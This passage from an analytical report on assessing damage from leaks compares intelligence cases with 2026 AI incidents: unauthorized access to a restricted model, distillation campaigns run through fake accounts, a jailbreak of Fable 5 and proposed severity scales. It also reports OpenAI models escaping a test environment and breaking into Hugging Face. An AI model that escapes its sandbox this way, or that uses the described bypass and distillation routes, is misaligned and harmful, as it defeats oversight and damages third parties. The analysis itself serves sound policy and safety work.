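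The assessor may also not know about other intruders. Someone who signs in with a legitimate user's password can look like that user in the logs. Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests it may have learned of this group from Bloomberg. Similarly, the CIA learned of the theft of its hacking tools only when WikiLeaks announced it had them.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through the approved companies, which made a leak almost inevitable. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people had access and that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in over a year. The chance of at least one leak would be

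1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86 percent.

Lindner also said that China must already have gained access, but offered no evidence. Even if somebody very likely got in, that does not show who it was. An assessor should report the probability of undetected access separately, without adding assumed users to the number found.

### Resold access

Groups like this one are a small part of the trade in access to AI models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes Chinese businesses that register accounts in bulk with fake identities and pass their customers' requests through intermediaries called transfer stations. Customers can pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. The sellers keep prices low partly by using free sign-up credits, splitting one subscription among several people and selling logs of their customers' conversations.

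The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of people. One account that Anthropic investigated served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, while thousands of accounts may belong to a single company.

Some sellers charge for a leading model but secretly provide a cheaper one, so an advertisement for a restricted model is weak evidence that the seller has it. An assessor could buy access and test the model on problems that the restricted model can usually solve and public models can't. Asking it to write a simple website would not help, because many models can do that.

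### How answers can train another model

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and saves its answers. It then trains a weaker model, the student, to produce the same answers. For each word the teacher wrote, the training program checks what probability p the student gave that word and calculates a penalty:

penalty = −ln(p)

If the student gave the teacher's word a 10 percent chance, the penalty is about 2.3. If it gave the word a 90 percent chance, the penalty is about 0.1. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over millions of words, so the student gradually becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. (In practice, models work with pieces of words.)

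The most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then also learn how to reach the answer. For this reason, Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning. Several Chinese companies found ways to make Claude write out its full reasoning.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, Anthropic put the total for May through July at over 151 million. At least 122 million of these must have taken place after June 5 or been missed in the first count.

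Anthropic's September figures for different companies cover periods of very different lengths, so daily averages are easier to compare:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
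| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic made these counts itself, and it competes with all five companies. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, including the first four in the table, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026).

Anthropic observed no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview. The campaigns used its public models, and the group in the chat channel probably had too few conversations to train a strong copy. If five people had each sent the model 200 messages a day for 14 days, they would have collected 14,000 answers, about one for every 10,000 in Alibaba's campaign. However, Anthropic's own research found that distillation can work well with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and labs can combine conversations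 bought from many sellers. The Chinese company SenseTime bought conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries.

Anthropic found that distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, can help the student gain biological or hacking abilities even when the saved conversations contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. The student doesn't inherit the teacher's safeguards. An assessor who confirmed that the group had only built websites could therefore rule out direct help with hacking, but would still need to find out how many answers the group had saved and who else had them.

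Closing accounts limits how many more answers someone can collect. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. It could still train on the answers it had already saved.

Saved answers lose value as better public models appear. On June 9, nine weeks after the group reportedly got in, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A US export order soon interrupted access to it. The group's head start was therefore about nine weeks for ordinary work such as building websites, but it may have been longer for hacking, because Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block that use.

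## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

An export order interrupted access to Fable 5 three days after its release because researchers had bypassed some of its safeguards. The researchers used a publicly available model, unlike the outsiders who reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview in April. Nobody disputed that Fable 5 had answered them, but there was disagreement over how much its answers added to what people could already do. Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models, and then proposed a scale for rating future jailbreaks.

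### The order and the evidence for it

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a few trusted Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and only those safeguards kept ordinary users from using the hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of June 12 Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig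 called the order an escalation in the use of export controls against advanced AI.

On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after its withdrawal.

The administration based its public case on who had reported the jailbreak, a source it called a "highly credible trusted partner", according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organization. The source's credibility is good evidence that the jailbreak worked, but not that the results were dangerous.

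Anthropic and CNAS also give different impressions of what happened before the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only "verbal evidence". CNAS writes that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. It also mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had bypassed the safeguards, while Anthropic understood that the government had seen only one potential jailbreak.

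Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, disputed that the Amazon report described a jailbreak. She said she was the only outside expert to have read it (Lyons, 2026, *Feds freaked over Fable 5*). If that is true, few of the more than 100 security experts who signed a letter about the episode can have checked the report themselves.

Anthropic argued that developers could release almost nothing if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak. The premise is sound. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A jailbreak's existence is therefore a poor reason to withdraw a model, and the decision has to depend on its severity.

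On June 12, however, officials had to decide before anyone had settled that question. A short suspension is defensible while someone finds out, especially for a model that might be far ahead of its rivals. The case for it weakens each day testing continues, because the suspension also does harm. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had lost access.

### Running the same tasks on other models

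Like a controlled experiment, Anthropic's test kept the tasks the same and changed only the model. If weaker models could also do what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers, the bypass had given the researchers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

Anthropic reported these results:

| Task in the Amazon report | Other models that could do it |
|---|---|
| Identify the same software flaws | Many weaker models, among them Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
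| Produce the one demonstration of an exploit | All eight models tested: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 |

The list includes other companies' models, as a fair baseline should. Anthropic had also said on June 12 that public models could find the flaws without a bypass, so an ordinary user could have got the same help finding them. That first statement did not mention the exploit demonstration, the more worrying of the two results.

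This is strong evidence that the jailbreak added little or no capability in the reported cases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders with access to the Amazon report could repeat the test fairly easily.

The evidence is a little weaker for finding the flaws than for the exploit, because Anthropic named only three models that could identify them and did not list any that had failed. It also did not publish how many attempts each model needed. If Fable 5 found a flaw on its first try and a weaker model found it once in fifty tries, both could find it, but Fable 5 would save an attacker time and money.

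A larger problem is that the tasks may have been too easy to show what the bypass could do. Anthropic described the flaws as minor and relatively simple, so models with very different abilities might all find them. The flaws were also already known, and the models may have seen descriptions of them in training. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well any of these models finds new flaws.

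The number of cases matters too. Imagine that the bypass would release help beyond any public model's ability on 20 percent of the programs someone might try it on. If researchers tried six programs at random, the chance that they would see none of this help is

0.8⁶ ≈ 26 percent.

A jailbreak could therefore be dangerous and still produce six unremarkable results. Researchers who want to show that a bypass works also have no reason to choose difficult programs, so their cases may be easier than a random sample.

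Anthropic concluded that the technique had not exposed any abilities unique to Mythos-level models. That is correct for the cases in the report. To show that it is true of the technique in general, Anthropic would also need to have tested the technique on problems that Mythos 5 can solve and public models usually can't, and its account does not describe such a test.

An assessor could run such a test with 100 difficult flaws. Suppose public models find 5 of them and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, finds 70. If Fable 5 with the bypass finds 6, the jailbreak is minor. If it finds 60, the jailbreak has released most of what the safeguards were meant to block, even if the original report looked harmless. Including Mythos 5 is important because without it, a low score for Fable 5 might only mean that the flaws were too hard for any model.

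The comparison also does not show what other people did with Fable 5 between June 9 and June 12. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. It could therefore search those conversations for the same technique, but unless it made an exception, it could keep the earliest ones only until about July 9. Anthropic did not report such a search in its June 30 account.

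### How well the safeguards held up

Fable 5's main defense against hacking requests is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin.

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three grades. A minor jailbreak produces an answer that lies within the safety margin and is very unlikely to be harmful. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic graded all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

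Working with the government, the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. Repeated attempts could still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. However, that many blocked requests would be conspicuous to anyone monitoring the account. Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

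When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had matched its results in the comparison test. If Opus 4.8 answers, the user may get much the same help as before, so the new classifier probably did little to reduce the hazard from the reported tasks. The classifier would be more valuable if the same technique also worked on harder problems. It also blocks more of the harmless requests that come up in routine programming.

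Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the export order, so it had no obvious motive to overstate their strength. But this is Anthropic's summary of the CAISI researchers' views, and it doesn't include their data. It also concerns the safeguards' overall strength, which does not determine whether a particular hole in them exposes anything dangerous.

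According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in its documentation for Fable 5 that the UK AI Security Institute had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer work by AI agents within days. Anthropic nevertheless said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

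*One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that the security vendor 0DIN tried jailbreaks it already knew about, and 11 worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so 11 is a minimum. The drop suggests that the safeguards had improved a great deal. But a count of jailbreaks, like a count of stolen documents, doesn't measure severity, and one jailbreak that releases a working attack matters more than ten that release trivia.

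The research organization FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, counting a jailbreak as universal if it worked broadly in at least one of the fields tested. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 expert-guided ones, covering hacking, explosives, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it broke the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, according to its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

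That is reassuring about Fable 5, but it doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. If 3 in every 1,000 random combinations worked, a test of 1,000 would still find none about 5 percent of the time. FAR.AI therefore treats the cost of breaking a model that withstood testing as a lower bound.

The $300 figure also affects the baseline. Anthropic compared Fable 5 with what other models would do for an ordinary user. A determined attacker can jailbreak those models too, so the baseline for that attacker is what the best of them can do without its safeguards.

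### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

During the dispute, the government and Anthropic had no common way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

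An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Output that other tools can match, or that an expert has to sort through for the few parts that work |
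| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | Many | A single flaw, which scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Little effort or experience with language models | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Already public, or almost as easy to find as if it were | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, which scores 0 |

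Anthropic uses "capability gain" for expertise in hacking and "ease of weaponization" for expertise in handling language models, though the two are easy to confuse. A jailbreak that only a very skilled prompter can operate might still produce attacks that impress professional hackers. It would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines an initial level.

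A jailbreak that is twice as useful to twice as many people does roughly four times the damage, so adding points makes more sense if each point stands for a multiple. If one point doubled the hazard, for example, two more points for breadth and one more for discoverability would multiply it by 2 × 2 × 2, or eight. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", which suggests something like this.

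On such a scale, zero points on an axis multiplies the hazard by one, leaving it unchanged. Without the stop, a famous and easy jailbreak that gave people no new information could still get a high total from the other three axes. The stop prevents this, but it also makes the boundary between zero and one on the first axis very important. A jailbreak that scores 3 on each of the other axes is CJS-0 if its capability gain is 0, but has a total of 10 points if its capability gain is 1.

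By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably be rated CJS-0. That rating would rest entirely on the comparison test, so an assessor who thinks the technique might work on harder, untried problems could not justify being confident in it.

Once the assessor has an initial level, a reviewer may raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of when to raise it:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
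- Nobody can fix the weakness soon.
- The jailbreak combines with another known problem to create a much greater risk.

The last of these covers the mistake NSA made with the *Pueblo*'s cipher machines.

The one-way rule makes it harder for a developer to lower an inconvenient result after calculating it. It offers less protection against low scores on the axes, which the developer may also assign.

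### How Log4Shell drops to zero

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and allowed attackers to take over a huge number of servers. A jailbreak that made a model find this flaw would have provided a large capability gain then, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool or model could find it. The gain would be zero today because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

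The following scores are invented, except that Anthropic's rules give a technique that works on a single flaw no points for breadth:

| Axis | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4 | 0 |
| Breadth | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 3 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 2 | Not scored |
| Result | 9 points | CJS-0 |

The model would do the same thing on both dates, but the rating falls because the baseline of widely available capabilities has risen. As SecurityBrief UK summarizes the principle, a jailbreak is severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires.

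Anthropic's assumption about 2021 leaves out what people could find without a jailbroken model. Log4Shell became public because people had found it that way. In early December, a jailbroken model would therefore have given attackers a head start over its publication, perhaps a short one. Even a short head start on a flaw that serious could have done enormous damage, because nobody would have begun to repair their servers.

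A later rating of zero also doesn't cancel earlier damage. Someone who extracted the flaw before it became public could have broken into a company that month and stayed inside its network for years. To assess that damage, an assessor needs the baseline from the date of the exposure. Today's baseline helps decide how urgently to fix the jailbreak. A later assessment can give a lower level because it starts with new scores, and the rule against lowering a level applies only within one assessment.

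Anthropic uses a similar comparison to decide what Fable 5 should refuse. Its classifiers are meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Searches that other tools can already do count as low-risk, although the classifiers still block many of them as a safety margin. The line has to move whenever someone releases a better public model.

### The CNAS proposal

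Ben Hayum, a research assistant at CNAS, published another set of four axes on June 26, four days before Anthropic first outlined its own. They overlap a good deal:

| CNAS axis | Least serious | Most serious | Closest CJS axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | Works for a single prompt | Works for many prompts in several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | Works in a single exchange | Works throughout long tasks that an AI agent carries out | None |
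| Unlocks | Releases low-severity or already available abilities | Makes possible severe harm that was otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | One sophisticated team can use it | Anyone can copy a published prompt | Discoverability |

Depth is a valuable addition. RAND's hacking trials suggest that agents can do much more than chatbots, so a jailbreak that fails after one answer is likely to be much less useful than one that keeps an agent working all night. The CJS scale may capture part of depth under capability gain or ease of weaponization, but an assessor could easily overlook it.

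Universality also covers more than breadth does, because the CJS scale is only for hacking. A jailbreak that released help with both hacking and biological weapons would score no higher on the CJS scale than one that released the same help with hacking alone. But CNAS gives no rule for combining its four axes, so two assessors could agree on all of them and still disagree about the overall severity.

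The proposals differ most over who should do the work. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process that would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on models from across the industry. Testing variants would address the main gap in Anthropic's comparison by showing whether a technique with harmless results in one case has dangerous results in another. Under this process, CAISI and the NSA would make the decisive measurement instead of the developer.

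The government would then match its response to the severity. It could ask the developer to repair the safeguards, restrict the model to people with verified identities or, in the worst cases, cut off public access. CNAS adds that the government could strengthen the likely targets, the only one of these measures that helps against someone who already has the model's answers.

### Criticism and later versions

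The CJS scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, calls Anthropic's axes a reasonable start but warns that CVSS has often misled people. A CVSS base score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is open to the internet. The US government nevertheless set repair deadlines by these scores for years, until its cybersecurity agency replaced them with a method that accounts for such circumstances.

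The CJS scale has a similar gap, because its axes describe the technique but not the setting where it is used. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer-service chatbot, where a jailbreak could be a nuisance, with a model that can operate a company's live systems on its own, where the same jailbreak could be a disaster. The axes also don't record whether anyone has used the jailbreak or been harmed by it. A CJS level helps a developer decide what to fix first, but an assessor still has to look for evidence of use and harm.

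Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale that others use to judge their models. It would prefer an independent owner, such as the security organization OWASP, which has been developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has an interest in its success, but the objection doesn't depend on which organization takes over the scale.

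A scale also depends on people reporting the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic opened a channel for outside researchers to report hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, published by AI Frontiers, praises the channel for letting anyone submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement and tell other affected companies. But the channel pays nothing, so a researcher who can sell a jailbreak elsewhere has little financial reason to use it. AI Frontiers also calls for an equivalent channel for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Quartz (2026) notes that Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable future models, which would let them look for jailbreaks before the public can.

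In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI developers founded, proposed its own CVSS-style rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, so the basic approach had gained support beyond the company that drafted it. A common industry scale would reduce the risk that every developer invents its own, but AI companies would still control the scale.

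## Recurring errors, and who should carry out the assessment

The table below compares the intelligence cases with the AI cases. Where nobody published an official damage assessment, it lists whoever came closest to making one.

| Case | Exposed material | Assessor | Baseline | Main error or gap | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS *Pueblo*, 1968 | Cipher machines, keys and documents | NSA and the Navy | What the Soviets already knew, for one machine | Rated the machines harmless without keys | John Walker had been selling keys since 1967 |
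| Pollard, 1984–85 | About 800 documents and 1,500 messages | A committee of the intelligence agencies, and Weinberger | What the United States officially shared with Israel, in Weinberger's argument | Weinberger wrote to influence the sentence | Little, since the committee's overall judgment is still secret |
| Ames, 1985–94 | Names of American agents | A CIA team and the Pentagon | What the Pentagon would have bought anyway, only loosely | Looked for purchases that tainted reports had decided alone | Hanssen had betrayed two of the same agents |
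| Chinese warheads, 1999 | Design information on the W-88 and other weapons | The intelligence agencies and the Cox committee | China's other sources, which nobody could separate | No estimate of time gained | Hui Zhang gives Chinese designers more of the credit |
| Manning, 2010 | About 700,000 files | A Pentagon task force | What insurgents could already see, for reports about bombs | Officials spoke of deaths without evidence | By 2013 the task force's head could confirm no death among the people named |
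| Snowden, 2013 | An unknown number of files | A Pentagon task force and a House committee | None published | Presented files he had touched as files he had stolen | Officials lowered their estimate in 2014 |
| Shadow Brokers, 2016–17 | NSA hacking tools | Security companies | What each group of hackers already had, established years later | Early accounts missed previous use of the tools | Two Chinese groups had used versions before the leak |
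| Vault 7, 2017 | CIA hacking tools | A CIA task force | None published | No logs, so the estimate ran from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes | None public |
| LLaMA and WizardLM-2, 2023–24 | Model weights | Nobody officially | None at the time | Nobody measured what the models added | Similar models soon became freely available |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | Anthropic | None published | No final account | Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Mythos |
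| Fable 5, 2026 | Answers obtained with a jailbreak | Anthropic | Other models, given the same tasks | The tasks may have been too easy | None public |

Only the Fable 5 assessor measured a baseline by testing what people could do without the exposure. The others estimated the baseline, applied it to part of the material or left it out. Most of the corrections in the last column came from outside the original team, for example from an arrest, a cross-examination or a security company's old records.

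The error counts in the table aren't a good guide to how common each kind of error is. Governments choose which assessments to release, and an accurate one may stay secret because nobody goes to court to obtain it.

### Errors that exaggerate the damage

When records are poor, assessors tend to count everything that could have been taken, as they did with the *Pueblo*'s documents and Snowden's files. Such a count can guide precautions, but people often repeat it as a count of actual losses.

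Some officials also stood to gain if the damage was judged to be grave, as Weinberger did in the Pollard case and some members of Congress did in Snowden's. This doesn't make their claims false, but the committee that assessed the Pollard documents, which had no judge to persuade, was much more measured than Weinberger.

Assessors who leave out the baseline exaggerate the damage, even when every figure is accurate. They would do this, for example, if they attributed the whole cost of WannaCry and NotPetya to the leak of the NSA's tools.

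### Errors that make it look too small

Organizations often judge their own failures too kindly, as NSA did with the *Pueblo*'s cipher machines and the Navy did after Walker's arrest. Both misjudgments could have happened without anyone lying, because people who run a system know many reasons why it should be safe, and admitting that it failed may mean replacing it and explaining why they didn't notice.

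The other common mistake is to treat harm that nobody has detected as harm that didn't happen. Imagine that investigators can trace one in five of the attacks that criminals carry out with a leaked model. If there have been three attacks, the chance that investigators have traced none of them is

0.8³ ≈ 51 percent.

A finding of "no known harm" would then have about a 50% chance, despite three attacks. An assessor who reports a count of zero should also estimate, at least roughly, what share of the attacks anyone could have traced.

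### Where the cases disagree

Undetected activity can lead assessors to overstate the damage as well as understate it. An assessor who didn't know in 2017 that Chinese hackers already had some of the NSA's tools would have overstated what those hackers gained from the leak. A worst-case estimate can also be too low, as the NSA's first estimate for the *Pueblo* was.

Some organizations criticized themselves harshly, as the CIA's task force on Vault 7 did. An assessment's candor may depend as much on its intended reader as on its author. The task force wrote a secret report for officials who needed to know what to fix, whereas Admiral Mullen was speaking to reporters when he suggested that WikiLeaks might have blood on its hands. But secrecy does not guarantee candor, since NSA's mistaken ratings were also secret.

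Officials don't always gain from raising alarm. In November 2010, Gates called talk of a foreign policy "meltdown" overwrought, but he may have wanted to reassure allies who had just read American diplomats' opinions of them. In the dispute over China's warheads, Zhang's later research partly supported both sides.

### The 2002 directive that delayed damage assessments

For several years, US intelligence agencies had to put off assessing the damage from a leak if someone might face trial for it. Under the Director of Central Intelligence's *Unauthorized Disclosures, Security Violations, and Other Compromises of Intelligence Information* (2002), the responsible official had to alert the director immediately and order a prompt inquiry into what had leaked. If a prosecution was possible, however, the official could not prepare a damage assessment until one of these things happened:

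- Prosecutors decided not to bring charges.
- A court accepted a plea agreement.
- The prosecution ended.
- The Attorney General or a deputy determined that an assessment would not jeopardize the case.

FAS's *Intelligence Policy on Unauthorized Disclosures (2002)* read this as implying that an accurate assessment might not always favor the prosecution. The inference is reasonable, but the directive gives no reason for the delay, and officials may also have feared that a written assessment would expose more secrets in court. An assessment can hurt the prosecution, as the task force leader's testimony about deaths did at Manning's sentencing hearing.

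The rule was bad for candor, whatever its purpose. An agency could know exactly which files had leaked and still have no official estimate of the consequences, so officials could describe the damage however they liked.

The 2002 rule could also have caused harmful delays. The Manning task force finished its report in June 2011, two years before the trial ended. Had the rule still been in force, the task force might have had to wait for the verdict, or for the Attorney General's permission, while Afghans named in the files were in danger. FAS's *DNI Directive on Unauthorized Disclosures (2007) Released* describes the directive that replaced the rule as "measured and matter of fact" by comparison. ODNI now asks only that an assessment not unduly interfere with a prosecution.

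AI developers can face the same temptation without any directive. After an exposure, a company's lawyers may advise staff not to write down an estimate of the harm, because a court could later order the company to hand it over. Following that advice would leave the company with no estimate to guide its response.

### Why AI developers may err in either direction

A developer that loses control of a model faces regulators, lawsuits and worried customers, so it gains by calling the exposure harmless. But it also sells models, and frightening claims about what a model can do help to advertise them.

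Both incentives were present in July 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. The description may well be accurate, but it is also good publicity. Two days later, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reported calls for more transparency.

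OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable capabilities. For a damage assessor, this is a claim about the baseline. It makes the hazard from any one model look smaller, so someone other than OpenAI should test it. "Soon" also needs a date, because a one-month gap would lead to a very different estimate than a one-year gap.

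No outsider obtained OpenAI's models, so this was not an exposure in the usual sense. It is still a good example of how quickly first estimates can change:

| Date of OpenAI's account | What OpenAI had found affected |
|---|---|
| July 21 | Hugging Face's servers and production database, and OpenAI's own research environment |
| July 28 | Also four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests |
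| August 26 | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, including full control of one; some private data; credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform; and administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster |

International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the number of Hugging Face servers was 41 and that the models had also reached hundreds of secrets stored on OpenAI's systems. The starting date also changed. By August, OpenAI had traced the first unauthorized internet access to May 26, weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between July 11 and 13.

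OpenAI deserves some credit for labeling its July findings as preliminary and then updating them. On July 24 it promised a full technical report but gave no release date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The report came out on August 26, five weeks after the first announcement.

OpenAI's estimates rose because it began with what it had confirmed, while the estimate of what Snowden took fell because officials had begun with everything he might have taken. An early figure is much more useful if the assessor says whether it is a minimum or a maximum.

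### What the law requires in December 2026

The main rules are California's SB 53, which is already in force; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027; the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice; and a US executive order. The European code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act, which requires those with the most capable models to report serious incidents. None of these rules requires anyone to estimate how much an exposure raised the hazard above the baseline.

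| Rule | Exposures that developers must report | Deadline | Estimate of the change in hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Access to weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury; other exposures mainly if catastrophic harm follows | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required |
| RAISE Act | Access to weights that leads to harm; other exposures mainly if catastrophic harm follows | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Not required |
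| EU code | Serious security breaches, including theft of weights; other exposures if serious harm follows | 5 days for theft of weights; 2 to 15 days for other incidents | Not required in the incident report, but the developer may have to revise its risk assessment |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | None | None | Not required |

California's reporting threshold is too high to catch most exposures in time. *California SB 53* (2025) counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only once it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer whose model was stolen last month has no duty to report the theft if the thief hasn't yet hurt anyone. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, which could be many months after the thief copied the weights.

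A developer usually has to report a jailbreak or a stolen password only after a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the catastrophe is a cyberattack, the model must also have carried it out without meaningful human oversight. So if a criminal gang closely directed a jailbroken model in an attack on banks that caused $2 billion in damage, the developer might not have to report it.

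The report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. California exempts these reports from its public records law, which may make developers more candid but prevents outsiders from checking what they say.

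SB 53 includes a kind of baseline. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in a similar form, unless the source is another foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), so a chemistry textbook counts but an open-weight model doesn't. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with other models would therefore not help the company qualify for the exclusion, though it is more useful for estimating what a jailbreak changed. California's approach has the advantage that developers can't excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one.

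The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which could include both false reassurance and false boasting. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, and an optimistic damage assessment would usually qualify.

New York adopted much of California's approach but set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Developers have 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* notes that the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and that unauthorized access to weights counts as an incident only if it causes harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the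 24-hour rule for imminent danger. The developer's report must include the same four items as in California, according to IRMI, an insurance and risk publisher.

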